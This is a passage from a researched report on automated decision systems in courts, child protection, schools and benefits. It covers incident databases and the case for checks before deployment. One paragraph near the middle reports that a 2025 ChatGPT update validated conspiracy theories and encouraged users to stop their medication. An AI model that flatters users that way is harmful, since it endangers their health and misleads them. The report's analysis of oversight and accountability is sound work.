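Judges' responses to a risk score in Kentucky created a racial gap that was not in the score. Stevenson's 2018 study of the state's bail reforms, which Narayanan quotes, found that risk assessment benefited White defendants more than Black defendants. Judges in mostly White rural counties became more lenient after receiving the scores, while judges in more racially mixed urban areas changed less. Within the same county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups.

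Suppose rural judges release 10 percentage points more of their defendants, urban judges release 2 points more, and each judge treats Black and White defendants alike. If 80% of White defendants and 20% of Black defendants appear in rural courts, the White release rate rises by 8.4 points and the Black rate by 3.6 points. A bias audit of the score would not reveal this gap. Stevenson also found that the overall increase in releases was small and that judges gradually returned to their old habits.

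Judges may also have good reasons to depart from a score. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied the use of risk scores in felony sentencing in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the researchers found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. One reason was that judges were lenient toward young defendants, who tend to have high scores. Judges have long shown mercy to young people because they consider them less responsible for their actions. Counting every such decision as a prediction error exaggerates how badly judges predict, and therefore how much an algorithm could help.

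Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang compared judges with an algorithm at each judge's own release rate, so that leniency alone would not make a judge look less accurate. They found that 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently by using information it didn't have, while the other 90% did worse. Banning all overrides would prevent the mistakes of that 90% but also lose the skill of the best judges.

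*Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviewed the research on risk scores in criminal courts and concluded that the scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### A score that helped protect children

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial in which social workers in one of Colorado's largest counties used a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. The county could investigate only about 30% of reports. Each weekday morning, teams of about five workers read the new reports, looked up the families' histories and agreed on what to do.

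The software predicted the chance that the agency would remove a child from home within two years, and converted it into a score from 1 to 20. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, and a score of 20 meant a 48% chance. The researchers randomly chose which families' scores would be available to the teams. Workers did not have to look at the scores or follow them, but they recorded them in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

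The researchers measured harm using statewide hospital records, which neither the workers nor the software had access to. They combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect into one index.

| Outcome | Without scores | Change with scores | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined harm index | 0 (by definition) | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Injury-related admissions per child | 0.17 | −21% | 0.068 |
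| High-priority visits per child | 0.54 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Children in the worst 1% for harm | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the scores had no effect. The main result only just meets the usual standard of 0.05, and the fall in injuries does not meet it. The researchers chose the six kinds of visit before the trial, but not the method of combining them or the test of the worst 1%. The tool's lead developer also co-leads the research program that the trial belongs to. However, all six measures moved in the same direction, and children's hospital visits did not fall overall, though they might have if parents had become more reluctant to seek care.

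Workers chose different families to investigate when they had the scores, but they did not investigate more families overall or become more likely to investigate children with high scores. Among children whom the teams decided not to investigate, those in the group with scores later suffered less harm, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognizing families who did not need a visit. Investigators also found injuries on 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%.

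Grimon and Mills think that the scores saved workers from piecing together a long family history, so they could give more attention to the new report, which the software did not use. When scores were available, the teams' notes more often mentioned siblings, custody, and how the present situation compared with the past. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where workers had written that something was unclear.

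The estimated gaps in harm between Black and other children, Hispanic and non-Hispanic children, girls and boys, and poorer and richer families all narrowed by half or more. None of these changes was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result because of a software error. Workers who had the scores also investigated fewer low-risk Black children, but only 170 children in the trial were Black, so the size of that effect is very uncertain.

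The county could not legally let the software decide alone. For example, state law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and a low score. In simulations, Grimon and Mills estimated that workers with the scores probably did better than the software would have done by itself.

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin had an accurate model for predicting which students would not finish high school on time, but no clear evidence that using it helped. From 2012 to 2023, the state's education department gave schools a risk score for each middle-school student. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, examined records of more than 200,000 students. Nearly 97% of students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those labeled high-risk.

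To estimate whether the label helped students, the researchers compared those with scores just above and just below the cut-off. These students were nearly alike, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off would probably be due to the label. The best estimate was that a high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2% to 12%, so the label may have helped quite a lot or not at all. The comparison would also miss any benefit shared by students on both sides of the cut-off, for example if a school used the scores to argue for more counselors.

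Earlier randomized trials of similar warning systems also found little benefit. In one trial of 73 schools and about 38,000 students, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but the researchers found no effect on suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Neither trial lasted long enough to follow most students to graduation.

One likely explanation for the Wisconsin result is that schools didn't know how to act on the scores or lacked the resources to do so. About two thirds of schools regularly logged in to the system, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) notes that the state never prescribed how schools should act on a score and did not systematically record what they did. A Colorado team could send an investigator when it was worried about a child, but a Wisconsin counselor who saw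 a high score might not have had a tutor available.

Schools also learned little from the scores that the state didn't already know. Five schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts in Wisconsin. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the state could have chosen students just as effectively using only facts about their schools and districts, such as size, budget and average income, because differences between students within the same school were harder to predict. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach would also give the state a much more practical way to improve graduation rates. It could put money into the schools with the most dropouts without rating any child. The researchers caution that the pattern might not hold in less segregated places.

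Even with a perfect risk score, a school may choose the wrong students to help. Suppose tutoring would reduce one student's risk of dropping out from 60% to 55%, and another's from 30% to 10%. A school that ranks students by risk will tutor the first, although tutoring the second would reduce risk four times as much. Narayanan gives the example of two college students who are equally likely to leave, one because he is struggling and one because he plans to start a company. Only the struggling student has much use for academic help. The Colorado workers may have considered who would benefit as well as who was at risk, which would explain how they improved results without investigating more high-scoring children.

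### Whether reviewers catch errors

Experiments can test whether the person who makes the final decision catches a system's mistakes. Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and two colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose among job candidates with the help of a simulated AI. Without advice, or with advice that favored no race, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favored one race, they followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. Some did so even though they thought the recommendations were poor.

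Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied experienced child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused a tool to show some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

The Pennsylvania workers could read the allegation and look up the family, so they had facts that could contradict a bad score. The résumés in the hiring experiment were about equally strong, so no one could tell from a single file that the advice was biased. A human override is therefore better protection against an error in one person's record than against a consistent bias in favor of one group. In the hospital study by Obermeyer and colleagues, doctors who could correct a biased score did little to offset it.

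In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people alone were better than the AI. The result fits the Colorado trial, in which the workers had information the software lacked.

Reviewers sometimes correct a tool in ways its managers can't see. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) cite studies of child-welfare workers who overrode bad recommendations or changed the information they entered to get a more sensible score. Changing the inputs may protect a family, but it also hides the tool's errors and corrupts the data for the next model. In their own study at a large Canadian agency, they found that language models could help track routine progress in case notes. But the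 models missed problems that took a social worker's judgment to recognize, and staff most wanted help with those.

An agency could test its reviewers during a shadow run by planting errors. Suppose it gives them 1,000 scores, 50 of them deliberately wrong. If they reject 40 of the wrong scores and 200 of the 950 correct ones, they catch 80% of the errors, but five out of six of their overrides are mistakes. The agency would learn that its reviewers are alert but not very good at telling which scores are wrong. Australia's aged-care assessors would correct none of the errors because they have no power to change a result.

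### What fairness statistics leave out

In all of these studies, the effect on people depended on much more than the score. Narayanan concludes that asking whether an algorithm is fair is close to a category error, because fairness is a property of the whole decision-making process. He argues that even if COMPAS had made as many mistakes about White defendants as about Black defendants, people could still reasonably object to jailing someone for a crime he might commit.

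A fairness statistic can also change even if the software stays the same. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) analyzes what happens when an agency ranks people by need and helps those at the top first. For example, 200 people might be waiting for housing, half from group A and half from group B. The highest-priority tier contains 18 people from A and 2 from B, the second tier 42 and 38, and the lowest tier 40 and 60. The agency treats everyone within a tier alike.

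| Homes available | Group A housed | Group B housed | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 9 |

As homes become scarcer, the ratio rises from 1 to 9 even though the ranking stays the same, while the absolute gap grows to 20 percentage points and then shrinks to 16. Depending on the measure, an auditor could report that inequality had risen sharply or fallen slightly. If group A really is in greater need, neither number is evidence of unfairness. Building more homes would help group B more than adjusting the software would.

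But statistics about groups can expose faults that nobody would otherwise find. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the racial gap in the hospital score to a faulty proxy. Such a fault would have been much harder to find in the separate judgments of hundreds of doctors. Narayanan partly agrees. He regards fairness measures as diagnostics that can warn of discrimination, but not as targets for a system to meet. He also credits campaigners and journalists with forcing some changes, including revisions to a British police risk tool after complaints that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighborhoods.

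But correcting a disparity in a hospital's score doesn't show that the patients it selects become healthier. To find out, a hospital would have to randomize the use of the new score and follow the patients, as the Colorado county did in its trial.

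## Counting the harm: incident databases, registers and surveys

Nobody knows how many people are harmed by automated decisions each year. Most of the inquiries, lawsuits and studies described so far examined a single system, often because someone already suspected a problem. Estimating how common harm is would require counts of both harmful decisions and all decisions, and neither count exists for more than a few systems.

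### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, is a public archive built mostly from news stories. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly contributed to harm, or nearly did. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a bank employee who stops a customer from paying a scammer. The editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

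An incident can be as small as one message or as large as a national program. The AI Incident Database's *AI-enabled decision support systems* page lists UnitedHealth's alleged use of nH Predict to deny care as one incident, with 21 reports. Rite Aid's years of using face recognition also count as one incident, as does a scam in which someone used a fake picture of a missing puppy to ask a Florida couple for a vet payment. Amazon's abandoned hiring tool also has an entry, although it isn't clear that the tool kept any woman from getting a job.

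The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and more automated monitor. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort roughly 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, which have directly or indirectly led to harm, hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm, and unrelated news.

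In September 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards. One of the hazards was a warning by the head of an Australian bank that AI could lead to large job cuts, so the total is not a count of harmful events. The monitor may also count some events twice, because it adds articles to an event for only four days and is likely to treat later coverage as a new event.

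Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the latest yearly totals. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and had stayed below 100 a year until 2022. The OECD monitor's count of incidents alone peaked at 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326 a month. The two series can't be combined because they overlap and use different definitions. As of July 2025, an AI incident still had no agreed definition, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

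### Why a rising total is hard to interpret

The AI Incident Database's total rose by 55% in a year. The increase could come from more harm, more news coverage or more work by the editors, and readers can't separate these causes using the database alone.

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers the 148 incidents that the database added from May through July 2026. Judging by their titles, 15 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Reports of fake election videos there had prompted Atherton to search the local press and work backward through earlier cases. Atherton cautions that such clusters partly reflect what the editors chose to research. Records can also be added years after the event. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, which police allegedly based on a face recognition lead.

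The OECD has tried to account for growing news attention to AI by dividing the number of incidents by the number of all AI-related news events. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk on the monitor, reported that incidents were rising but this ratio was stable. By September, the monitor's website said incidents had fallen as a share of AI news.

Much of the rise in the OECD's count may therefore reflect the growth of AI news in general. But a stable share doesn't mean that harm is stable. If twice as many agencies adopt AI, and both the harm and the news coverage double, the share stays the same even though twice as many people are hurt. The share would also fall if the news carried more stories about AI investment, even if the number of people hurt didn't change.

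### Denials that never make the news

Few of the 148 new records concern decisions that affect people's jobs, homes and benefits. Scams and impersonation account for 27 and political influence for 25. Atherton put only eight under public-sector power and automated institutional decisions, and five under employment, pricing and profiling. Even these 13 include an alleged military targeting error and a claim that software helped gas stations coordinate their prices. The only one about scoring job applicants is an allegation that tools made by the company Eightfold AI did so secretly.

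Someone whom software rejects for an apartment may never learn that software was involved. This makes the rejection harder to report on than a fake video, which is made to be seen, or a scam, whose victim usually finds out that the money is gone. A reporter needs a person who knows what happened and is willing to talk, and preferably some documents.

The databases' own rules can also leave harm uncounted. Under the editors' guide, a source that shows a statistical disparity but no identifiable events is an "issue", not an incident, so a study could show that a model disadvantages thousands of people without adding to the total. The OECD's system starts with events tagged with concepts such as machine learning or facial recognition, so it could miss a story about a benefits formula as simple as Robodebt's.

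Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that the database may underrepresent harms that happen inside private organizations or as "ordinary administration". They also expect it to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language news. A lack of records about a sector is therefore not evidence that the sector is safe.

Surveys of organizations don't depend on press coverage, but they have a similar weakness, because an organization can report only the incidents it has noticed. A lender that never checks its refusals, for example, will have no wrongful refusals to report. In a survey by the AI Index and the consulting firm McKinsey, 8% of organizations reported an AI incident in 2025, the same share as in 2024. Among those that did, the share reporting three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

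### How many people are exposed

Another approach is to count everyone these systems assess, whether or not they are harmed. The best-known American estimate comes from TechTonic Justice, an advocacy group founded by Kevin De Liban, one of the lawyers who fought Arkansas's home-care formula. Its report *Inescapable AI* (2024) concluded that AI decides some basic aspect of life for essentially all of the country's 92 million low-income people. It documents AI use in areas such as public benefits, health insurance, housing, work and schools, and estimates how many low-income people AI reaches in each.

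The 92 million are everyone with an income below twice the federal poverty line, so the estimate assumes that almost everyone in this group encounters at least one such system. That is plausible for a person who rents a home, applies for jobs and has public health insurance, but evidence that some landlords or states use a tool does not show that all of them do. The figure also gives the same weight to software that makes a decision and software that slightly influences one, and it includes people who were correctly approved. It is a rough upper estimate of exposure and does not measure how many people were harmed.

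Surveys of employers produce very different numbers depending on the question. The figure of more than 80% mentioned earlier covers many kinds of hiring tools. In a 2025 survey by the Society for Human Resource Management, an American professional association, 43% of organizations used AI for human resources work, up from 26% a year earlier. About half of those used it in recruiting, and 44% of those recruiting users had it screen résumés, which is only about 10% of all the organizations surveyed. Some uses of AI in hiring, such as writing job advertisements with a chatbot, don't involve scoring applicants. But large employers receive far more applications than small ones, so the share of applicants screened by software could be much higher than the share of employers that use it.

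### Registers of government algorithms

Governments could provide a more reliable count, since they can require their agencies to list the systems they use. So far, these lists have been very incomplete.

- In the Netherlands, the Court of Audit asked 70 government organizations about their AI and counted 433 systems in a 2024 report. Only 5% of them, or about 22, were in the public algorithm register. Some of the rest were still experiments.
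- In the United Kingdom, 37% of the 87 public bodies that answered a 2023 survey by the National Audit Office had already deployed AI. The government made its register mandatory for central departments in 2024, but the register contained only 33 records in January 2025, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.
- In the United States, the Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that 15 of the 20 agency inventories it reviewed had incomplete or inaccurate data.

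Some of these figures are two or three years old, and the registers have grown since. The Dutch comparison is the most informative because the auditors checked the register against their own list. Without such a list, an outsider can't tell whether an agency with a short register uses little AI or has reported little of what it uses.

The registers also leave out most private employers, lenders and landlords, although the EU's AI Act extends registration to the developers of some high-risk systems. To help estimate harms, a register would need to record not just the systems but also how many decisions each one made, how many people appealed and how many of them won.

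### What people say has happened to them

Surveys can reach people who never sued or spoke to a reporter. In 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, published a survey of about 3,500 people in the United Kingdom. Two thirds said they had encountered harm from AI at least a few times. The most common kinds were false information (61%), financial fraud (58%) and deepfakes (58%).

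People can encounter a deepfake without being hurt by it, so the two thirds are not all victims. The answers are also skewed toward the visible harms that fill the incident databases. Only 18% of respondents knew about the use of AI to assess welfare eligibility, while 93% had heard of driverless cars. People who don't know that such systems exist can't report being treated unfairly by one. Others may blame an algorithm for a decision that a person made.

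A better survey would question a random sample of people drawn from the deployer's own records, but deployers rarely share them.

### The missing denominator

Suppose lawyers and journalists find 500 people whom a system wrongly denied a benefit. If the system made 5,000 decisions, it got at least 10% of them wrong, and the agency should probably switch it off. If it made 5 million decisions, the 500 known errors are 0.01% of the total, which might be better than human caseworkers would manage.

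The second figure is reassuring only if most of the errors became known. If only one wrongful denial in 100 did, there were 50,000, or 1% of all decisions. An incident database usually doesn't include the number of decisions or the share of errors that become known. Atherton and McGregor therefore advise researchers not to compare the safety of different systems using incident counts unless they have a defensible measure of exposure.

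### Turning complaints into statistics

Some researchers want to collect complaints systematically, as health authorities do for drugs and vaccines. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose that people affected by a particular system report their experiences to one place. An administrator would combine the reports over time, look for patterns and act on any it found. The administrator could be the developer, a deployer such as a hospital, or an outside body. The researchers knew of no such mechanism for AI in mainstream use.

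Dai and colleagues' main model is the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System. A single report proves little, because some people fall ill after a vaccination by coincidence. Officials instead look for illnesses that are reported unusually often after a particular vaccine, and then investigate. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Later analysis of the reports helped show that the added risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues think that breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start would have revealed this sooner.

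Complaints need to be analyzed together as well as collected. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to the companies involved, which have to respond. Academics have found troubling patterns in the bureau's complaint database, but Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement action or new law that had come from insights in the data.

The researchers imagine a nonprofit that gathers complaints about one bank's loan algorithm. In their example, 20,000 people apply, 2,000 of them from group A, and the nonprofit receives 400 complaints of unfair refusal, 100 of them from group A.

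| | Applicants | Complaints | Complaints per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2,000 | 100 | 5.0 |
| Everyone else | 18,000 | 300 | 1.7 |

Group A complains three times as often. This could mean that the bank wrongs its members more often, or that they are more likely to complain when wronged. If every complaint is justified, complaints per applicant equal the rate of wrongful refusals multiplied by the chance that a wronged person complains. So if members of group A are at most twice as likely to complain when wronged, the bank must wrong them at least 1.5 times as often as everyone else. The nonprofit would have to defend the assumption about complaining, and it would need to know how many people in each group had applied.

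Reports can reveal faults that are too rare to show up in a test before launch. Suppose a fault affects one person in 5,000. There is an 82% chance that a pilot with 1,000 people will include nobody affected. Once the system has made 5 million decisions, the fault will have affected about 1,000 people. If only 5% of them complain, the administrator will have about 50 similar reports.

They can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, or that begin after launch. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it was validating conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. The company had not identified the problem beforehand and withdrew the update after about a week. Dai and colleagues point out that this fault was easy to share on social media, while one that affects a small group may never attract attention.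 For example, people are unlikely to share news of a wrongly reduced benefit payment widely.

Some failures occur outside the software. Robodebt's letters went to old addresses, and many people confirmed an annual income without knowing how the agency would use it. A test on past cases would have missed both problems, but recipients could have described them in the first weeks.

None of this would work unless the deployer told people that it had used an automated system in the decision, ideally with a link for complaints in every refusal letter. Even then, people with the least time or confidence might not report harm, and an organized campaign could flood the reporting system. The first reports would also arrive only after people had lost a loan, a job or a payment.

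## The argument for checks before deployment, and the objections

The argument that deployers should check an automated decision system before using it on people at scale has four premises:

1. Such a system can seriously harm many people before anyone corrects it.
2. The prospect of lawsuits and fines gives deployers too little reason to prevent the harm.
3. Correction and compensation afterward undo only part of it.
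4. Checks before use catch enough faults to justify their cost, including the cost of delay.

MiDAS (Michigan's system of automatic fraud findings), Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal show that such harm can happen. Nobody knows what share of systems causes it, so these cases support checks on systems that could do serious damage, but not on all software. The other premises are more open to dispute.

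### Why lawsuits may not be enough

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that determine whether lawsuits or regulation will control a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, how likely that party is to be sued, and what each method costs to run.

Lawsuits work well when the people running a risky activity understand it better than a regulator could. Deployers could know their own systems best, but often they haven't tested them. For example, many hospitals relied on Epic's own accuracy figures for its sepsis model. A rule that requires testing makes the deployer measure the risk, so the regulator doesn't have to know it in advance.

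Courts can't collect more than a defendant owns. A small vendor whose tool screens applicants for hundreds of employers could do far more damage than it could pay for. Large insurers and governments can usually pay, but when a government loses a case, taxpayers pay rather than the officials who approved the system.

The main weakness of relying on lawsuits in this field is that people are unlikely to sue. People who don't know that software rejected them won't sue, and few people will hire a lawyer over $200 a year, roughly the largest mortgage overcharge that Bartlett and his colleagues estimated for a typical borrower. Group lawsuits help, but someone has to notice the pattern first.

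Administrative cost partly favors lawsuits. Under the negligence rule, a defendant pays only if it took less care than the court considers reasonable. Shavell (2012) showed that this rule is inherently cheaper to administer than regulation in one respect, because courts examine a defendant's conduct only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to examine harmless activities too. But each case is expensive. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar victims receive.

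Suppose a system has a 20% chance of doing $50 million of harm, and checks costing $2 million would cut the chance to 5%. The checks would reduce expected harm by $7.5 million, from $10 million to $2.5 million, so they are well worth it. But if victims recover only a tenth of their losses, the checks save the deployer just $0.75 million in expected payments, and a deployer that cares only about its own costs will skip them.

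In general, if checks cost *c* and reduce the chance of a harm *h* by Δ*p*, they benefit society when Δ*p* × *h* is greater than *c*. They benefit the deployer only when *r* × Δ*p* × *h* is greater than *c*, where *r* is the share of losses that victims recover. In this example *r* would have to be at least 27%. The formula leaves out the customers and reputation a company loses when its system fails, which make checks more attractive to it. These losses are a weaker incentive for a welfare agency, whose claimants can't go elsewhere.

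Courts could instead raise the damages. If only one harm in ten leads to a successful suit, Shavell's rule is to award ten times the loss, here $500 million. Higher damages deter only defendants that can pay them. A vendor with $30 million in assets would expect to save just $0.45 million by doing the checks, and it would need about $133 million in assets to expect to save $2 million. Courts would also need a good estimate of the share of harms that lead to a successful suit.

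### Lawsuits and minimum standards together

Regulation is also flawed, because a regulator often can't tell how dangerous each deployer is. If it sets one standard for everyone, low-risk deployers spend too much on checks and high-risk ones spend too little. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) concludes that it is generally best to use both regulation and liability. The required standard can then be lower than it would be without lawsuits, because the threat of a suit leads the riskiest parties to do more than the minimum. This doesn't hold when suits are so unlikely, or the parties' assets so small, that the threat has no such effect.

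For example, suppose two small deployers could each do $5 million of harm and a large one could do $50 million. Each has a 20% chance of causing that harm. A basic test costs $0.1 million and cuts the chance to 16%, while a full audit costs $2 million and cuts it to 5%. The table gives the combined cost of checks and expected harm, in millions of dollars, if each deployer obeys the rule and otherwise does whatever costs it least.

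| Rule | Victims recover 40% | Victims recover 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits only | 6.5 | 10.1 |
| Basic test required, plus lawsuits | 6.3 | 9.9 |
| Full audit required, plus lawsuits | 9.0 | 9.0 |

When victims recover 40% of their losses, the large deployer voluntarily pays for a full audit. The small deployers would skip even the basic test, so requiring it is a cheap improvement. When victims recover 10%, the large deployer does only the basic test, and the best single rule is to require a full audit from everyone, even though full audits of the small deployers waste money. A regulator that could distinguish large deployers from small ones would require the full audit only from the large one. The total would then be $6.3 million in both columns, which is the main argument for sorting systems by risk.

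Lawsuits can also fail when every victim sues and every defendant can pay. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, studied companies that don't know how much care a court will demand. Such a company chooses its level of care *x* to minimize

*C*(*x*) + *R*(*x*) × *A*(*x*),

where *C* is the cost of care, *A* is the expected harm and *R* is the chance that a court will find the care inadequate. Society would want it to minimize *C* + *A*. Because *R* is below 1, the company benefits from only part of any reduction in harm. But more care also makes it less likely to lose in court, which pushes the other way. Kolstad and colleagues showed that companies take too little care when the legal standard is very uncertain, and may take too much when it is nearly clear.

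In the earlier example, suppose the deployer had a 20% chance of being found negligent if it skipped the checks and a 10% chance if it did them. The checks would lower its expected payments from $2 million to $0.25 million. They would cost $2 million, which is more than the $1.75 million saved, so the deployer would skip them. Lenders face similar uncertainty, because nobody has settled how thoroughly they must search for a less discriminatory model.

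In the model, a minimum standard set in advance always leads companies to take more care, so it corrects this kind of neglect but would make matters worse if companies were already too cautious. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) completed the proof in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* by adding a mild assumption. Kolstad and colleagues added that regulation may have to work alone if a harm is so new that its consequences are unclear, or so thinly spread that the victims may not notice it.

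### Harm that is hard to undo

Calculations like these treat harm as a sum of money that a court can order someone to repay, but no payment is enough for some losses. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that when compensation can only be partial, as with death or serious injury, relying on negligence suits alone is inefficient, and the best policy may combine them with safety standards. Few automated decisions kill anyone directly, but some cause harm that a refund can't undo, such as the years a family spent in debt or the therapy a patient missed.

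When an automated system handles many cases, a fault can harm more people before it is corrected. At Robodebt's rate of 20,000 letters a week, a fault that took three months to notice would affect 260,000 letters. Testing is also better value for large systems, because the cost of a test depends little on how many people the system will assess. A $200,000 test that prevents an average of $10 of harm per person is worth doing for any system used on more than 20,000 people.

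Systems also become harder to remove as organizations come to depend on them. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma. When a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, change has become slow and expensive. Michigan's unemployment agency, for instance, laid off nearly all its fraud investigators when it installed MiDAS, so it could not simply go back to the old process.

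Collingridge's argument gives only qualified support to checks before deployment. He doubted that anyone could predict a technology's effects well, and recommended keeping decisions easy to reverse. By that reasoning, a small pilot during which the agency keeps its old staff and procedures is worth more than a written impact assessment.

The table shows how long correction took for four of the public systems described earlier.

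| System | Launch | Early warning | Halt | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2015 | Late 2014, from government lawyers | November 2019 | A$112 million in 2022; A$475 million more due from October 2026 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2013 (risk model) | August 2017, from the National Ombudsman | October 2019 (recovery rule) | At least €30,000 per victim, promised in December 2020; many further claims open in 2025 |
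| MiDAS | October 2013 | By early 2015, from people appealing | August 2015 | $20.8 million refunded in 2017; $20 million settlement in 2024 |
| Australian aged-care tool | November 2025 | Before launch, from expert advisers | Still in use | None announced |

Michigan stopped its automatic findings in less than two years, but the last settlement came nine years later. In both Australian cases, the government went ahead despite warnings. Officials had the legal advice and the results of a pilot for Robodebt, so more information would not have been enough to stop it. A check would have helped only if someone outside the project had seen that evidence and had the power to block the scheme before it started. Most of these systems are known because they went badly wrong, so the delays may be longer than usual.

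*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines a broader set of cases, covering 40 campaigns to end the use of harmful algorithms. In 24 of them, at least one organization had given up the algorithm. Most did so by choice, often after bad publicity. Oregon's human services department had been piloting a child-welfare risk score for four years when the Associated Press published a critical story, and the department decided within two weeks to stop using it.

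Withdrawing a system took much longer, often several years, when courts or regulators had to force the decision. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home-care budgets an algorithm had cut spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to secure a settlement. Consumer products such as chatbots were withdrawn faster than systems that organizations used on people who might not know about them. Systems built into an organization's routine were especially hard to remove, and officials who lost in court had to quickly find another way to allocate care.

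Stopping an algorithm rarely helped the people it had already hurt. Johnson and colleagues found that most organizations did not reconsider past decisions or pay compensation. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three of the people whose home care its formula had cut, but hundreds of others in the same position got nothing. The organization that developed the formula didn't have to contribute and could go on supplying it elsewhere.

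Missouri published its plans for a home-care algorithm before using it. This gave legal aid groups, researchers and nurses time to fill out assessments for 1,200 patients and estimate how the algorithm would affect them. According to Johnson and colleagues, some organizations that announced their algorithms in advance dropped them before anyone was hurt. Their study covers campaigns against algorithms that left plenty of public documents, so it leaves out algorithms that organizations quietly fixed or abandoned.

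### Licensing, and uses that should not start

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the American lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an agency modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new drugs before companies can sell them. The agency would classify algorithms by complexity and risk and set standards for their design and performance. It would require only disclosure for some algorithms, but makers of the most dangerous ones would have to prove them safe and effective before selling them.

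The comparison with drugs suggests testing whether risk scores help people, which is a demanding standard. A drug trial measures whether patients get better, while most tests of risk scores measure only whether the predictions come true. Wisconsin's dropout score predicted well but did not clearly help students. A risk score's accuracy is also less likely than a drug's effects to carry over from one hospital to another. Epic's updated sepsis model needed very different thresholds at different health systems, so a single national approval would not have made it safe to use everywhere without local tests.

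In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale went further and proposed making high-risk systems unlawful by default. To get a license, a developer would have to show that its system was not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate, and that it had a legitimate purpose and legal basis.

Their proposal would shift the burden of proof from people who say they were harmed to developers. Derek Mobley has to prove that Workday's software discriminates, even though Workday holds the records. Under a licensing system, Workday would have to produce evidence that the software is fair before selling it. But no developer can prove that a system is fair by every measure, because some measures conflict, as the COMPAS dispute showed. The regulator would have to decide in advance which measures matter for each use and how large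 a gap between groups it will tolerate, because otherwise it could refuse any system it disliked.

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues questioned whether some systems should exist. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and basing a decision on that prediction. They reviewed 387 news articles, reports and other documents, found 47 real uses, and tested the eight most consequential against seven common criticisms. Three of the criticisms are that accurate predictions may not lead to good decisions, that training data seldom match the people a system is used on, and that a proper appeals process removes much of the promised saving.

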